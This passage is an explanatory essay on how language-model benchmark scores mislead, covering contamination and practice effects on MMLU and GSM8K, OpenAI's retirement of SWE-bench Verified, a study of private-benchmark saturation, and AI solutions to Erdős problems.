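C is the computing power used in pretraining, c_e is the level below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computing power. The researchers chose that date because developers began around then to describe adding question-and-answer material to pretraining data.

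The advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. When they tested the models again, the advantage had shrunk to half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant.

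Contamination could have produced the original advantage if newer models had seen more of the test items. MMLU normally lists four lettered options and asks for a letter. When the researchers scored models on the answer whose text the model gave the highest probability, the newer models' advantage fell from about 7 points to less than 1. A model that had memorised only the correct letters would show the same fall, so the reverse experiment is more convincing. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which researchers usually score by the probability of the answer text, newer and older models did about equally well. When the researchers rewrote both benchmarks with lettered options, the newer models pulled ahead by 12 and 11 points, apparently because they had become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

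The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model mathematics as well as a format, so it may have closed a real gap in skill. However, models trained with more computing power still scored higher after the fine-tuning.

These differences can change how models rank. Before the extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat Llama 2 and Pythia models trained with similar computing power. After it, the three families followed nearly the same trend, and none was clearly better. Developers usually adapt a base model before using it, so the first ranking would have been a poor guide for choosing between them.

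Such comparisons also affect estimates of progress over time. The researchers plotted the best accuracy available at each level of computing power, once for the older models and once for all models, and measured the area between the curves. Giving the models equal practice cut this measure of progress from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. Because the measure compares accuracy at the same level of computing power, it leaves out whatever developers gained by using more of it. It also leaves out running costs. Llama 3 8B, for example, roughly matched Llama 2 70B after using a similar amount of computing power in training, but it is much cheaper to run because it is smaller.

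### Ability that an unfamiliar test hides

A reader could make the opposite mistake with the Pythia models, which all scored at chance on MMLU, and conclude that they had learned nothing about its subjects. After extra training on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, they did about as well as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 models trained with similar computing power. Those questions were a tiny amount of text compared with the pretraining data, so the models had probably learned most of the material already. In general, older models gained far more from the extra training than newer ones did.

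A model's score on an obscure competition can understate its ability in the same way. Suppose someone fine-tuned the model in the invented example on problems from other years of the little-known competition, and its score on the original problems rose from 45% to 60%. Part of the old gap would then have come from the model's inexperience with that kind of problem. The 15 points might not all reflect ability the model already had, since it might also have learned some new mathematics from the fine-tuning.

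The two raw scores therefore tend to be poor measures of capability. Contamination and practice raise the score on the famous source above what the model could do on unfamiliar problems, and unfamiliarity lowers the score on the obscure source below what it could do with a little preparation. Which error matters more depends on the intended use. A teacher who wants help with standard contest problems will probably see something close to the model's clean accuracy on the famous source. Someone who has problems in an unusual format and can't train the model on them may see something closer to 45%.

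### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, understated models' capability for one reason and overstated it for another. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

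The most common flaw in the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, found in 35.5% of them, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing a correct fix. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task description never mentioned. For example, one task describes a single bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, but the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once and the tests check all three. Models often fixed the bug described and still failed.

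The audit found flaws in at least 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500. A programmer who failed all of them but solved every other task would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could earn without prior knowledge of the tasks.

Some models did have prior knowledge of the tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used a second model to check for this in the strongest cases.

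The 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Some of those points may not come from contamination. In one task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework that the task comes from. Release notes fall outside our definition of contamination, and an experienced Django programmer might know the same thing. But that knowledge wouldn't help with a company's private code, and many people read the benchmark as a guide to that kind of work.

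OpenAI concluded that improvements on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful gains in real-world software development, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's evidence justifies dropping the benchmark, because a few more points near 84% could come from either skill or exposure. But OpenAI didn't estimate how many points exposure had added to any model's score, so the evidence doesn't show that the earlier gains were false. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases of exposure and no model could reproduce a complete repair.

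### Do private benchmarks behave differently?

If contamination were the main reason scores rise, scores should rise more slowly on private benchmarks, whose items developers can't collect from the web. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 text benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between the public and private ones. It didn't measure how quickly they saturated, so it doesn't show that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones, though people sometimes cite it for that claim.

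A benchmark is saturated, in this study, when its scores can no longer separate the best models. The researchers took the highest score, s₁, and the fifth highest, s₅, and divided the difference by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are nearly tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7.

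This is weak evidence about contamination. Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, and even if two of those were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%. The index also takes the highest observed score as the ceiling, so a private benchmark on which five leading models all score 10% counts as saturated although none of them can do it. And a tie between leading models doesn't show how they got their scores, since they could all have memorised the items or mastered the skill.

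The index also depends on how the researchers account for the size of the test. Their standard formula treats a benchmark of 400 items as if it had 20, the square root of 400, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. If the top model scores 80% and the fifth scores 76%, this formula gives an index of 0.91, which they class as very high. Counting all 400 items gives 0.15, which is low. When they counted every item in their own data, the ranking of benchmarks stayed almost the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five.

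Akhtar and colleagues think benchmarks can become saturated without leaked items, because developers' repeated efforts to improve on a fixed test can bring scores together. Older benchmarks in their study tended to be more saturated, which fits this explanation, but the researchers say their data can't identify the cause.

A drawback of private benchmarks is that outsiders have to trust whoever runs them, a concern Truong, Wang and colleagues raise in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* Anyone can read the tests in SWE-bench Verified and confirm the flaws OpenAI described. If a private benchmark had the same flaws, only its owner could find them.

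### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem has no published solution for a model to memorise. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that points in a suitably scaled square grid give about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, for some constant C. The C/log log n term shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

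OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose and was not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem.

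Remembering the literature would, if anything, have misled the model, because most experts believed the conjecture. But the model did rely on published ideas. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the proof and traced its main ingredients to earlier work in number theory. Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of ever larger number systems that contain many more elements of length exactly 1. Number theorists already knew how to build such sequences, but nobody had used them to solve this problem.

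Applying published methods to a new question is part of what people mean by mathematical ability, so it doesn't count against the model as a memorised answer would. It does affect what kind of ability the result demonstrates. Bloom points out that a human would have needed to try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persist with number systems beyond the Gaussian integers, and know the relevant theory well. Few people would have done all of this, and he credits the model's success to patience combined with very broad technical knowledge. Another of the nine mathematicians, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, guesses that an expert would have needed only a few short hints to find the proof. Even so, he would have recommended it without hesitation for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

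Some problems listed as open already have a published solution. Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini found a remark in a 1981 paper that had solved one of Erdős's problems unnoticed. A model trained on that paper could have recalled the solution and appeared to discover it. An overlooked solution is less likely when a problem is famous and many specialists have worked on it, as with the unit distance problem. An unusual method also makes recall less likely. Physics World describes another Erdős problem, unsolved for 60 years, that a language model solved in under a page by abandoning the probability-theory approach mathematicians had used.

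We also can't infer a model's success rate from one solved problem. OpenAI tested its model on a collection of Erdős problems, and a single success could be one among many failures. Epoch AI, a research group, lists undisclosed attempts, undisclosed costs and unknown amounts of human help among the reasons such announcements are hard to interpret. A solved open problem therefore can't replace a benchmark, and a model that solves one may still have an inflated score on SWE-bench Verified. But solving one does rule out the view that models can only repeat solutions they have seen.

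A later experiment makes it less likely that the unit distance result was a fluke. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that coordinates many AI agents on research problems. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, the system worked on the same problem for 15 rounds and produced a 22-page draft built on the same central idea as OpenAI's proof. This counts as an independent discovery only if Gemini's training data ended before OpenAI published its proof. The researchers also knew by then that the conjecture was false, and any sign of this in the instructions would have been a valuable hint. Gowers, who had thought a little about the problem himself, says it never occurred to him to try to disprove it.
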